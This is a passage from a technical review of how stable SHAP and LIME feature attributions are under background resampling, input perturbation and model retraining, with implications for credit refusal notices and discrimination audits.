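On Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting serious late payment, the five runs disagreed about the leading feature in about two-thirds of cases. The leading feature rarely changed on German Credit and Diabetes, where most of the disagreement came from features further down the list. On German Credit, longer lists also changed more often. The top two features changed in 14% of comparisons, the top four in 36% and the top five in 46%, averaged over four ways of choosing the background. US refusal notices often give four reasons, so the top-four figure is the most relevant to a lender.

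The researchers compared disagreement with random reference models because a distance such as 0.5 has no obvious meaning alone. For rankings, they took two copies of one list and scrambled each slightly at random, making a scrambled order less likely by a constant factor for each pair of features that changed places. They used the average distance between the scrambled copies as the reference. For Euclidean distance, they twice divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random and measured the distance between the two results. In both cases, they tried a range of parameters and used the lowest reference value as the threshold.

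By this standard, the share of Euclidean distance comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model at 100 rows. The researchers call this an illusion of stability, and the example of the near-equal attributions shows how it can arise. But the two thresholds differ greatly in strictness. For three-feature lists, the threshold was below 0.5, the smallest possible nonzero distance, so any change in the list counted. The 49% therefore means that two runs named different top-three sets about half the time. For Euclidean distance with ten features, the researchers' formula gives a lowest threshold of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with randomly drawn backgrounds were on average no more than 0.010 from the explanation that used all the training data, so almost no pair of runs could have exceeded the threshold.

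The reference models also cannot independently show that the observed variability is large, since Hwang and colleagues chose the amount of scrambling partly because it matched that variability. The raw frequencies, such as 42.9% for the leading feature, are stronger evidence because they do not depend on any reference.

The rejected loan applicant Alice, whose two lists of reasons did not overlap, was a real case in the German Credit data. The five runs for her gave these results:

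| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs with the feature in the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

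No feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. The existing credit lines feature, which appeared among her main reasons in one list, made the top three in only one run, and its median attribution was close to zero. Her case is far from typical. Under the ranking reference, five runs would disagree this much only 0.2% of the time. For the median applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

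Alice's explanations varied even though the model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a repeatable explanation. Across the datasets, cases with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 generally had less stable explanations than cases below 0.1 or above 0.9. On Give Me Some Credit, several kinds of model showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that many attributions in that dataset are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them, but the study did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features in individual cases.

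### Stable but far from the full-data answer

Compressing the background data into cluster averages makes SHAP explanations more repeatable, but they can differ from those based on the full data. Hwang and colleagues used 100 cluster centres found by the K-Means algorithm as the background and compared the results with explanations that used the whole training set. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when the background was 100 randomly drawn rows. An auditor who looked only at repeatability would still have preferred K-Means.

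The K-Means values are not strictly wrong, because cluster centres define a different comparison group. But a lender using them would be inaccurate if it said it had compared an applicant with its past applicants. The software rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value in the data, and the resulting combination may not belong to any real person.

The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison. For some neural networks, the model's output differed between the sampled and full-data runs, by up to 0.22 for the FT-Transformer on this dataset, so some of the measured difference in the explanations could come from the model instead of the background.

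Hwang and colleagues also admit that they could not fully control the random seed for sampling groups of features. With up to ten features, Kernel SHAP can cover every group, so the background data should account for the variation in those datasets. On Diabetes, disagreement did round to zero once every run used the full training set as background. On German Credit, which has 16 features, the top three features still changed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons for the two neural networks even with the full background, probably because Kernel SHAP sampled the groups. The researchers also made only five runs per case and used one test portion of each dataset.

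Two more experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in other settings. When conditional Shapley values were estimated on Diabetes with new seeds, the leading feature changed in 5–6% of comparisons, slightly less often than with marginal values. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the leading feature changed in 34–38% of comparisons and the top three in about 80%. With so many features, 1,024 groups are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

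### How much computing a stable ranking needs

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. The error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms this for a sampled version of Kernel SHAP and shows that a standard formula estimates the error well from as few as 256 sampled groups. An analyst can therefore use a single run to estimate the sampling error that comes from the groups, but not the error that comes from the background.

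How many samples are enough depends on how close the attributions are. Goldwasser and Hooker give a formula for separating two features with attributions φ₁ and φ₂, when the individual samples have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

$$n=\left(\frac{z}{\phi_1-\phi_2}\right)^2\left(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2\right)$$

Here z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. If both standard deviations are 0.1 and the attributions differ by 0.01, each feature needs about 770 samples. A gap of 0.001 would require about 77,000, and no number of samples can separate two features that are exactly tied. At some point, reporting a tie makes more sense than drawing more samples.

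Larger backgrounds also help, but they lengthen the calculation. On Give Me Some Credit with the FT-Transformer, Hwang and colleagues raised the background from 100 rows to 1,600, and the share of comparisons with different top-three sets fell from 49% to 19%. One run at 100 rows took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor for all 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds per case. If running time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take more than two weeks for the whole set but under three minutes for one applicant. Using all 36,000 training rows would take about an hour per applicant, which is practical for an auditor with one complaint but probably not for a lender that sends thousands of notices.

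Choosing the rows more carefully gives mixed results. The "compress then explain" method picks 100 rows that together resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature changed in 32.0% of comparisons with this method, down from 42.9% with random rows. On German Credit and Diabetes, the method did slightly worse than random rows.

Analysts can also remove the randomness. When the model has few features, SHAP can cover every group of them and use the full background dataset. For LIME, Visani and colleagues describe a variant by Zafar and Khan that uses training rows near the applicant instead of random copies. This variant gives the same explanation every time, but it may approximate the model badly where there are few training rows. Applicants with unusual profiles, who may have the most reason to complain, could therefore get the least reliable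 explanations.

### From credible intervals to verified ranks

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that report the uncertainty of each attribution as a credible interval, a range that should contain the value with a stated probability. In one case from the COMPAS criminal-justice data, LIME's results with 100 altered copies contradicted its results with 2,000. The intervals at 100 copies overlapped, which would have shown a reader that the order of the attributions was unsettled.

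The methods can also use a small pilot run to predict how many more copies are needed for a desired precision. For images of the handwritten digit 4, this number ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter levels. A single default will therefore be too high for some cases and too low for others.

The researchers computed 95% intervals from 100 copies and checked how often they contained the value from a run with 10,000 copies. The intervals contained that value 91–97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88–98% for BayesSHAP, depending on the data. The larger run used the same method and settings, so this test covers only sampling error. If LIME's linear fit describes the model poorly, the interval can be narrow and still miss what the model does.

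Goldwasser and Hooker's later work addresses which feature ranks first, a question that an interval for each attribution does not directly settle. Their procedure tests whether the top-ranked feature really has a higher value than every other, and corrects for the fact that the same noisy run ranked it first. If the test succeeds, the procedure moves to the second rank, and it continues down the ranking until a test fails. The result is the number of leading ranks that the data support at a chosen error rate.

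They applied it to neural networks trained on five datasets, explaining each of 30 inputs per dataset 50 times. The error rates always stayed within the promised limits. On German Credit, with a 5% error rate, the procedure confirmed only one rank for the median input, and for more than a quarter of the inputs it could not confirm even the top feature. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that the top feature is fairly stable on this dataset but the lower ranks are not. A feature can also rank first in most runs without being confirmed at a 5% error rate.

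Goldwasser and Hooker also wrote two algorithms that keep sampling until they can verify the ranks an analyst asks for. Repeating an ordinary test after each batch and stopping at the first success would verify too many rankings, because each test is another chance for a false positive. One algorithm avoids this with a stricter test that remains valid at any stopping point, and the other discards the samples behind a failed comparison and draws new ones. The second algorithm draws more samples only for features whose order is in doubt. For one person in a US census dataset, it used only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which ranked first by a wide margin. The algorithm with the stricter test often reached its sampling limit before it could confirm the full order of the top five features.

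The guarantees assume that the errors are roughly normal and independent and that the estimates are correct on average. They apply only to rankings of the quantity that the settings define, so verifying a ranking computed against cluster centres does not show that it would hold against a different reference.

Goldwasser and Hooker's tests also work for global rankings, but they test the order of the features, not the size of each score. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), analysts had no valid way to calculate confidence intervals for the average absolute SHAP value, the usual measure of a feature's overall importance. The paper develops estimators for this average. Discrimination audits would benefit most because they depend on such averages.

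### A study in which SHAP hardly varied

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) reached a much more favourable result for SHAP. They ran several explanation methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets and compared the distributions of neighbouring features' attributions across the runs. If two features' distributions barely overlap, the order between them is reliable. Their measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

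An explanation counts as k-stable if every pair of its top k features is separated by at least 0.9. For two features with normal distributions of equal width, this requires their averages to be at least about 2.7 standard deviations apart. At that distance, if their errors are also independent, a single run would put them in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

On a Diabetes dataset and a dataset about customers who leave a company, SHAP scored 1 for every neighbouring pair, because its attributions were practically identical in all 50 runs. On the other two datasets, about heart disease and mobile phone prices, some features overlapped, but SHAP still did better than LIME in most cases.

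This result differs from the 30% that Hwang and colleagues found on Diabetes, most likely because the two teams varied different things. Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for each run. Conti and colleagues gave SHAP and LIME the same background dataset and do not report redrawing it. With a fixed background and few features, Kernel SHAP has little or nothing left to sample. The 30% also came from a neural network, while Conti and colleagues tested simpler models.

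Both results can therefore be right, and an audited party could quote whichever one favors it. Knowing that SHAP gave the same answer in 50 runs is of little use without knowing whether the background data changed between runs. Holding the background fixed is legitimate if the auditor chose those exact rows as the comparison group. If the rows are only a sample of past applicants, fixing them hides the largest source of variation.

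### Slightly changed inputs

An auditor can also test whether an explanation survives a slight change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure for this kind of stability. It searches the inputs x′ within a small distance ε of the original x for the one that changes the explanation most relative to the change in the input:

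$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Mathematicians call such a bound a local Lipschitz constant. A value of 5 means the explanation can change up to five times as much as the input. No value counts as good in general, so the researchers used the measure only to compare methods. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compared each case with similar cases in the test set instead.

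LIME and SHAP were less stable than gradient methods in these experiments. In the most striking example, the search found an altered photograph of a dog that looked the same as the original to the human eye. The model gave both versions the same breed with almost the same probability (0.7308 and 0.7307), but their gradient explanations were very different. The plain gradient involves no random draws, so chance cannot explain the difference.

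With LIME and sampled SHAP, chance alone can produce a large ratio of explanation change to input change. Two runs on the same input differ, so the measured change in the explanation stays above zero as the change in the input shrinks. Random variation of 0.045 between runs, divided by an input change of 0.01, gives a ratio of 4.5 even if the explanation does not respond to the input at all. An auditor should therefore use the same random draws for both inputs, or first measure how much the explanation varies when the input stays the same.

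Smoothing can guarantee some stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) times the change in the input, where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the random noise. Doubling the spread halves this bound, but the explanation then describes the individual case less closely because it averages the model over a wider area. The guarantee is weakest for models with steep gradients, whose outputs can change most when an applicant's data changes slightly.

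Explanations for similar inputs should sometimes differ, because the model treats those inputs differently. If a lender's model treats incomes below €30,000 differently from those above, applicants one euro either side of that threshold should receive different reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge this problem. They conclude that someone tracing a model's errors needs an explanation that includes the model's unstable behaviour, while someone studying the underlying subject may want an explanation that is more stable than the model. Most audits are closer to the first case, since the auditor has to describe the system as it is.

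*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) addresses the clearest version of the problem by counting only cases in which the model's predicted class stays the same. If a small change to the input turns a refusal into an approval, the first explanation covers why the model refused and the second why it approved, so a faithful method has to give different answers. A test that included such pairs would penalize faithful methods and reward ones that ignore the model. It would also count a model's fragile decisions against the explanation method.

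One study applied five alterations, such as rotation, added noise and JPEG compression, to about 70,000 images and compared four explanation methods on four neural networks. Its score averages three kinds of agreement: the spatial pattern, the order of the pixels and the overlap of the 100 most important values. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.72, integrated gradients 0.46, GradientSHAP (a sampled method that uses gradients) 0.43 and LIME 0.33. Grad-CAM probably scored higher partly because its coarse heat maps blur small changes. Even so, its 100 most important values overlapped by only 0.31.

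The argument for the filter is more convincing than the reported numbers. The researchers report that some alterations changed the predicted class in more than 99% of cases, but they used networks whose output layers they had not fitted to two of the three datasets, which makes predictions more likely to change. Their retention figures are also hard to reconcile, because about 13% of pairs kept their prediction when averaged by type of alteration and about 35% when averaged by dataset, although both averages should cover the same conditions. The low scores for rotated images also need careful interpretation. The researchers compare heat maps pixel by pixel and describe no step that rotates them back, so an explanation that correctly followed the object to its new position would score lower.

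The filter is also loose, because a prediction can keep its class while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. An auditor of a credit model could set a tighter condition, such as a change of less than 0.01 in the predicted probability. The two dog photographs would pass that test easily, so they are better evidence of a fragile explanation than most pairs in the larger study.

A model can give two inputs the same probability for different reasons. A decision tree, for example, can send two similar applicants down different branches that end in the same score, and the correct explanations then differ. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal activity, rather than with the change in the input alone. An auditor needs access to the model's internals to make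 the full comparison. With only inputs and outputs, the auditor can show that an explanation changed while the prediction did not, but may be unable to tell whether the explanation method or the model's reasoning caused the change.

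## Retraining the model with a different random seed

The auditor retrains the model with a new seed to see whether the explanation could change when the lender trains its model again, which rerunning the explanation on the same model can't show. The auditor keeps everything else fixed, including the cases to explain, the background data and, as Hwang and colleagues did, the explanation software's own random draws, so that any change in the explanation comes from the model.

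### Equally good models that work differently

Model multiplicity occurs when many models predict about equally well but work differently inside. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey, traces the idea to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), most research since then has looked at models that give the same person different predictions. But two models can also reject the same applicant for different reasons. Developers typically deploy a single model without considering the alternatives, according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), so the applicant sees only one set of reasons.

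When features are correlated, two models can make nearly the same predictions but weight the features very differently. Suppose a risk score is a weighted sum of two features, A and B, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.98. One model gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3, and another model reverses the weights. Their scores for a person differ by 0.4 × (A − B), which is typically about 0.08 because A and B are nearly equal for almost everyone. The scores themselves have a standard deviation of about 1. If the true risk depends equally on A and B, the two models are equally accurate. Yet A gets more than twice as much credit as B in the first model, and the reverse is true in the second.

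### Why no ranking can suit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated features cannot have all of these properties at once:

- It is faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking places that feature higher.
- It is stable: the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
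- It is complete: it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

"Faithful" has a narrow meaning here. The ranking has to match the model's attributions, whether or not those attributions match what the model does.

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features A and B in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives A the larger attribution and another that gives B the larger one. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say A above B. Because it is stable, it ranks them the same way for both models. But the second model gives B the larger attribution, so a faithful ranking has to put B above A, which is a contradiction. If the ranking instead puts B above A, the first model leads to the same contradiction.

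The researchers verified this proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. The proof is short, and its practical relevance depends mostly on whether its assumption holds. They show that it does when A and B are interchangeable in the data and the training algorithm treats them the same way. Swapping the two names then changes nothing, so each order occurs in half of all models. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, and correlation alone does not guarantee that the assumption holds. In data on 32,581 loans from the US lender Lending Club, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but retraining never made their order unstable, because age contributed about three times as much.

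An auditor can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the properties. Ranking each model separately gives up stability, and reporting ties gives up completeness.

### Why boosted trees can favour an early choice

Gradient boosting builds a model by adding small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that an early choice between correlated features can reinforce itself, which they call first-mover bias. If the first tree splits on income, it removes part of the signal that income shares with the applicant's debt ratio. Both features become less useful to later trees, but income remains slightly more useful than debt ratio, so later trees tend to choose it again.

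Their simplest derivation does not establish the effect. It assumes that the outcome equals A plus noise and that A and B have a correlation of ρ. They calculate that, after one step that uses A, A would reduce the remaining error 1/ρ² times as much as B would, or 1.23 times as much at a correlation of 0.9. But the ratio was already 1/ρ² before that step, since only A affects the outcome. They concede that when both features matter equally, this simplified version of boosting alternates between them and no bias builds up. They attribute the bias in real software to properties of actual trees, such as split thresholds and depth, and to randomly restricting which features each tree can use.

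The simulations are better evidence. In groups of five features with a correlation of 0.9, the leading feature's share of the credit grew with the number of trees in a single model, but stayed flat when the same number of trees was spread over independently trained models. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave less reproducible rankings than any of the eight other methods in the main comparison. It also predicted less accurately than the usual single model, with an error of 0.733 against 0.613, and its rankings were the least reproducible even when the features were uncorrelated. First-mover bias therefore can't explain the whole difference in reproducibility.

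*The Attribution Impossibility* contains a formula for the size of the bias. With T trees, the first-chosen feature should get T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each other feature in its group (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If credit is proportional to the number of splits, the first feature's advantage is

$$\frac{\text{splits on the first-chosen feature}}{\text{splits on another feature in the group}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

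The reasoning is that once a model has used the first feature, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the second feature's variation is new information. The researchers then counted the splits in real boosted models:

| Correlation | Formula | Trees of depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
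| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula is roughly four to eight times too high. For trees with a single split, the researchers get a good fit by changing it to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is about 0.6. They justify this by showing that one split captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Neither version fits deeper trees well. At depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, and at depth 10 it is above 2 even when the correlation is weak. Credit is also only loosely proportional to splits in deeper trees.

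The ratio measures how unevenly one model divides credit between two features, not how often retraining reverses their order. If the features are interchangeable, half the models give A more credit whether the typical ratio is 1.3 or 5.

Changing the random seed changes the model only if training involves chance. XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, returns the same model for every seed if each tree uses all the rows and all the features. Fifty models trained this way gave identical rankings, so an auditor who changed only the seed would see perfect agreement and learn nothing about multiplicity. When the researchers instead trained each version on a different random 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features became unstable.

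### How often the order reverses

"Flip rate" can refer to two measures. Suppose 63% of retrained models rank A above B and 37% rank B above A. The reversal rate, the share of models that depart from the more common order, is 37%. The probability that two randomly chosen models disagree is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 47%. Caraker and colleagues use the first measure in some experiments and the second in others. The two are nearly equal for pairs with a split close to 50/50, but not for more stable pairs.

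Their largest survey covered 77 public datasets, and they trained 20 XGBoost models on each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), they found at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 and a reversal rate above 10%. One such pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, so datasets with more features are more likely to do so. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

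The unstable pair of features may also be unimportant. In the German Credit data, the researchers examined job type and telephone ownership, neither of which was among the model's four leading features. The survey is therefore strong evidence that reversals are common somewhere in a ranking, but only weak evidence that they affect the top few reasons a refused applicant would see.

The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound, because testing 20 models would miss about two-thirds of the pairs with a true reversal rate of exactly 10%. But searching many pairs also produces false alarms. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they varied independently, the chance of at least one crossing it would be 79%. The true share of unstable datasets could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

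Results on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, depended on the design of the test. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Across all 435 pairs of features, 162 (37%) were unstable, but in that experiment each seed also came with a new division of the data into training and test rows. When the researchers fixed the division and changed only the training seed, the number fell to 102 pairs (23%). The 37% figure therefore overstates the effect of the seed. The researchers attribute the drop to the fixed test cases, but the training rows had stopped varying too, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

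Neural networks varied more on the same dataset. Retraining made 87% of pairs unstable, while rerunning the explanation on a fixed network made only 11% unstable.

The closest test of refusal reasons used simulated data. Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model produced the explanation. The most common change was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might see as nearly the same reason.

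It is still unclear how different two features must be before their order settles. Caraker and colleagues ran two experiments with a correlation of 0.9, varying the difference between the features' true effects on the outcome. In the first, the order flipped 48% of the time at a difference of 0.2 and still flipped 40% of the time at 0.5. In the second, it never flipped at 0.2. The researchers conclude from the first experiment that one effect must be nearly twice the other, and from the second that a small difference is enough. They do not explain the conflict, so neither conclusion is settled. An auditor has to retrain the model to check its stability, because a correlation and an estimated effect are not enough to infer it.

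### Averaging over retrained models

The main remedy is to explain several retrained models and average their attributions. Let Δ be the average gap between A's attribution and B's across all models that the procedure could produce, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, an average of M models puts the pair in the wrong order with probability

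$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. "Wrong" here means different from the order in the long-run average. Suppose the noise σ is three times the gap Δ:

| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the wrong order | 37% | 23% | 15% | 5% | 1% |

Reducing the chance to 5% takes about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where σ is the noise and Δ is the gap. This means 25 models when the noise is three times the gap and 98 when it is six times the gap. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the researchers estimate that about 120 would be needed. Averaging 25 models still gave a flip rate of 30% for this pair, so their general statement that 25 models bring the rate below 1% doesn't hold here. They report that the rate fell to zero with 50 models,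 but they had trained only 50, so every average of 50 used the same models.

Averaging over seeds makes rankings much more consistent when features are strongly correlated. In their first-mover study, Caraker and colleagues measured the rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means identical rankings. On the breast cancer data, it rose from 0.38 for the usual single model to 0.86 for an average over 30 seeds. On the California housing data, where features are less correlated, it was already 0.97 for single models and hardly changed with averaging.

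The researchers also propose a more elaborate method called DASH. It trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their explanations. DASH reached 0.93 on the breast cancer data, but in simulations with linear relationships it did no better than changing only the seed.

An auditor may still have good reason to prefer the simpler average. DASH lets each tree use only 10–50% of the features, so the models spread credit among correlated ones. Its average therefore describes models trained with DASH's settings, which may differ from the lender's. In one simulation, only one feature affected the outcome, and a second had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The second feature got 6.8% of the credit in single models, 7.4% in the average over seeds and 8.9% with DASH. The rankings became no more stable,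 because every method already gave the same order in every run.

Averaging over seeds does not remove the dependence on the training data. In an experiment that crossed seven data samples with seven model seeds, the data sample accounted for 74% of the variation that remained after DASH averaging. A claim that extends beyond one dataset therefore requires retraining on new data samples as well as with new seeds.

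### What a Z score above 1.96 establishes

Two averages almost never come out exactly equal, so the auditor needs a rule for when to report a tie. Caraker and colleagues use the statistic

$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where D̄ is the average gap between the two attributions and s is the standard deviation of the gap across the M retrained models. If Z is below 1.96, they treat the order as unreliable. If it is higher, they call the ranking stable and put the flip rate at about 2.5% or less.

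The second part of this rule conflicts with their own formula, under which a single model reverses the order with probability Φ(−Z/√M). With 25 models and a Z of 1.96, that is Φ(−0.39), or 35%, so about a third of retrained models would reverse an order they call stable. A Z of 1.96 is reasonable evidence that the average over many more models would have the same order, but it doesn't show that individual models agree.

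Adding models makes the misunderstanding worse, because a smaller gap is then enough to reach the same Z. At a Z of 1.96, the single-model reversal rate is 19% with five models and 42% with 100. For a rate of 2.5%, Z would have to be 1.96 × √M, where M is the number of models, or 9.8 with 25 models.

A low Z doesn't prove a tie either. When the noise is three times the gap, ten models give a Z of only about 1 on average. The researchers suggest reporting a tie if Z is still well below 1.96 after ten models, but auditors who used this shortcut would often report a tie between features that differ. An auditor can prevent both misreadings by publishing, beside the Z score, how many retrained models ranked one feature above the other, for example that 16 of 25 ranked income above the debt ratio.

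### Is a proxy audit a coin flip?

A proxy is a feature that can stand in for a protected trait, as postcode can for race. Caraker and colleagues claim that when a proxy is correlated with another feature of similar importance, the result of a proxy discrimination audit that explains only one model is a coin flip. Two auditors who examined separately trained models would then disagree half the time.

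This follows from symmetry when the features are exactly interchangeable, but the theorem's condition is much looser. For a single model, it allows any gap up to roughly two standard deviations of the noise, and near that limit only a few percent of models would reverse the order. Even when the standard deviation of the noise is three times the gap, 63% of models would give one order and 37% the other.

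The claim also depends on what counts as a finding. In the proof, the audit flags postcode when it outranks the other feature. Suppose the attributions are 0.20 for income and 0.18 for postcode in one model, and the reverse in another. The ranking changes, but both models rely heavily on postcode. An auditor who instead flagged postcode when its attribution exceeded a set threshold could reach the same finding for both.

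Retraining can also change how much a model relies on postcode. Whether this undermines the audit depends on how the auditor worded the claim. If the claim is that the lender's training procedure tends to produce models that rely more on postcode than on income, the auditor has to retrain, because one model is only one of many the procedure could produce. When two features are nearly interchangeable, which one ranks higher in a single model is close to random.

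Retraining with a different seed produces a different model, so explaining the retrained model does not measure the deployed one a second time. If one model relies on postcode and the other doesn't, two auditors who each examine one of them can report different results and both be correct. Caraker and colleagues write that the audit's conclusion depends on the seed, "not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute". But the seed affects the conclusion by changing that reliance. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that their theorem describes the set of possible models and that a fixed model can have a reproducible ranking.

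If the deployed model used postcode to refuse people, that remains true even if 24 retrained versions would not have done so. A clean result applies only to the model tested, so an auditor of a lender that retrains every month has to repeat the audit or test the training procedure.

### The refusal notice, worked both ways

Caraker and colleagues apply their argument to US refusal notices, using an example in which income and debt ratio are strongly correlated. The main reason given for a refusal is income when the model is trained with one seed and debt ratio when it is trained with another. They recommend averaging 25 models and telling the applicant that the two factors are jointly the main reasons, and they describe this notice as honest and compliant.

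Suppose half of the lender's possible models rely mainly on income and half on the debt ratio, while missed payments count equally in all of them. The deployed model is of the first kind. The attributions for one applicant are:

| Model | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| A retrained model of the other kind | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average over equal numbers of both kinds | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

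A notice that gives two reasons would list income and missed payments if it used the deployed model's attributions, but income and debt ratio if it used the average across retrained models. The notice based on the average would include a factor that barely affected this decision and leave out one that mattered more. Because the US rule requires accurate reasons, the notice should use the deployed model's attributions, with the explanation method rerun enough times to settle their ranking.

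Now suppose the bank's validators want to document what the training procedure tends to produce. The deployed model would mislead them, because it makes the debt ratio look as if it hardly matters. The average corrects this but makes the models look as if they weigh the two factors equally, which none of them does. It would be clearest to report that about half the models rely mainly on income and half on the debt ratio. In the first-mover study, Caraker and colleagues recommend recording the deployed model's ranking beside the average, which is safer than using the average to describe both the deployed model and the training procedure.

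The lender could make the two answers agree by deploying all the models and averaging their predictions. The Shapley values of an averaged prediction equal the average of the models' Shapley values if the output scale and background data are the same. The bottom row of the table would then describe the system that made the decision, and a notice citing income and debt ratio would be accurate. DASH leaves the original model in service, so its average describes a combined system that the lender doesn't use.

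*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, a paper on clinical decisions, reports that groups of models that can decline to decide also reduce conflicting predictions and improve accuracy.

### Text classifiers built on language models

Training seeds also affect which words appear to drive a language model's decision. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, used CamemBERT, a French language model, to classify news articles as information or opinion. They trained 200 versions that differed only in the seed and kept the 100 most accurate. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst of these was not statistically significant. They explained only texts that all 100 models classified the same way, using a method that traces the output back through the network to give each word a relevance score.

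Changing the seed affected the explanations much more when the researchers trained the whole network than when they trained only its final classification layer. For one 51-word text, they took the seven most relevant words from each model. Across the 100 models with only the final layer trained, these included just ten different words. The fully trained models together selected most of the words in the text. This makes sense because full training changes far more of the network, which leaves more room for different solutions.

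The detailed results cover only one short and one long text, and "not significantly different" is a loose standard for equal accuracy. With a test set of 1,000 articles and an accuracy of around 90%, models could differ by nearly two percentage points and still pass the researchers' test. However, all the models classified each explained text the same way, so the different word lists don't come from different decisions.

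Bogaert and colleagues also show that some measures can miss differences between the explanations of retrained models. Their earlier measure, a signal-to-noise ratio, can stay the same when models swap the relevance of two words. They now recommend correlating each model's word scores with the average over other models. This correlation detects swaps but misses a shift that raises or lowers all the scores equally, so they also plot the spread of each word's scores.

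Caraker and colleagues offer weaker evidence from DistilBERT, a small English language model. They trained it on film-review sentiment with five seeds and ranked words by how much attention each received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad", but with only five models, a different order in one is enough to put a pair over their 10% threshold for instability. They also report a figure of 88%, but it comes from adding random noise to the network's weights instead of retraining it, so it doesn't measure the effect of a training seed. Attention is also a doubtful measure of what drives an output, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

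Auditors can train a small classifier 200 times, but few could retrain a large commercial language model even once. They can more easily retrain the tools they use to examine it, such as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into features. These networks have their own training seeds.

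## Testing explanations of language models' internals

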